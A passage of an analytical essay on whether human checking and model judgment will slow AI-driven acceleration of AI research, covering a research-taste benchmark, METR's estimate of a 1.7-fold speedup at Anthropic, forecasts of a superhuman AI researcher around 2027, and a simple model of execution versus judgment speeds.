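Other findings point to weaknesses in judgment. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, although none of the experts' submissions did either. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving, which is harder to check than any of this.

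Models may also be able to skip some checks by predicting their results. When forecasting the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best models closed about half the gap between a naive guess's error and the lowest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. This is much slower than the three-month doubling, and it suggests that experiments will remain necessary for some years.

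### Forecasts based on measured acceleration

By November, the AI Futures Project had new evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term means that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even the most optimistic of the forecasters had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

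The biggest single influence on the change was METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues conclude from it that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. This fits METR's central estimate that progress is 1.9 times its historical pace, because METR attributes about 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, to AI. Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of an effect this large by November at less than 4%. Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires researchers' productivity to rise by more than 1.7 times, because progress also depends on computing power.

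Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reads the report similarly in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, though she didn't work on it or see the unredacted version. She thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold in its safety policy, which is a doubling of the pace of progress plausibly caused by AI. She also notes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

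This evidence weakens the argument for a bottleneck more than a longer time horizon would. A time horizon measures what agents can do, without counting the time people spend checking their work. The pace at which a company's models improve already reflects the time its staff lost to checking and wrong results. If AI has made the whole process of improving models 1.7 times as fast, checking hasn't cancelled the gain so far.

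But METR's estimate is based on clearly defined tasks, and the gains may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. The extrapolations are also questionable. One extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI leads, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leads" here means that Claude completes most of a task under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. Another extends employees' own estimates of how much faster they work, which Lifland and colleagues warn may be too high. The simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but none of them accounts for checking separately. They work only if checking slows progress no more in the future than it has so far.

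Checking matters more for forecasts of full automation than for forecasts of faster progress. A company can speed up its research by automating only the easily checked parts, but it can't do without human researchers until AI can also handle the parts that are hardest to check. The acceleration METR measured is therefore better evidence of continued fast progress than of a particular date for full automation.

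### A lasting brake or an improving ability

One argument that checking will keep limiting progress is that models' judgment improves slowly. Greenblatt thinks that models acquire judgment mainly from *pretraining*, the first and broadest stage of training, and that pretraining improves perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. A larger supply of results could also overwhelm the people who check them. On October 6, OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI.

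The opposing view is that AI also learns to check solutions. Newer models write better tests for their own work, as Opus 5.0 did, and a model that fails less often leaves fewer mistakes to find. The mathematical errors were found within a day, and a proof checker would have rejected any proof that depended on them.

If judgment improves more slowly than execution, progress can be much slower than we would expect from the time horizon alone and still be very fast. Suppose research time is split equally between execution and judgment, and that execution speed doubles every three months but judgment speed only every nine. After a year, execution is 16 times as fast and judgment about 2.5 times. Research as a whole is then more than four times as fast, even though judgment takes up 86% of the remaining time.

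The disagreement is about whether judgment keeps improving on work without a clear score, which TasteVal can help test. If each new model loses about half its efficiency when the score is hidden, the lack of an easy check delays progress by a few months. If newer models lose more than older ones did, the delay is growing. The results so far suggest a fixed delay, but two models on four tasks are too few to settle the question.

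An AI that predicts results well could reduce the number of full-scale training runs, but even perfect judgment wouldn't shorten the final run.
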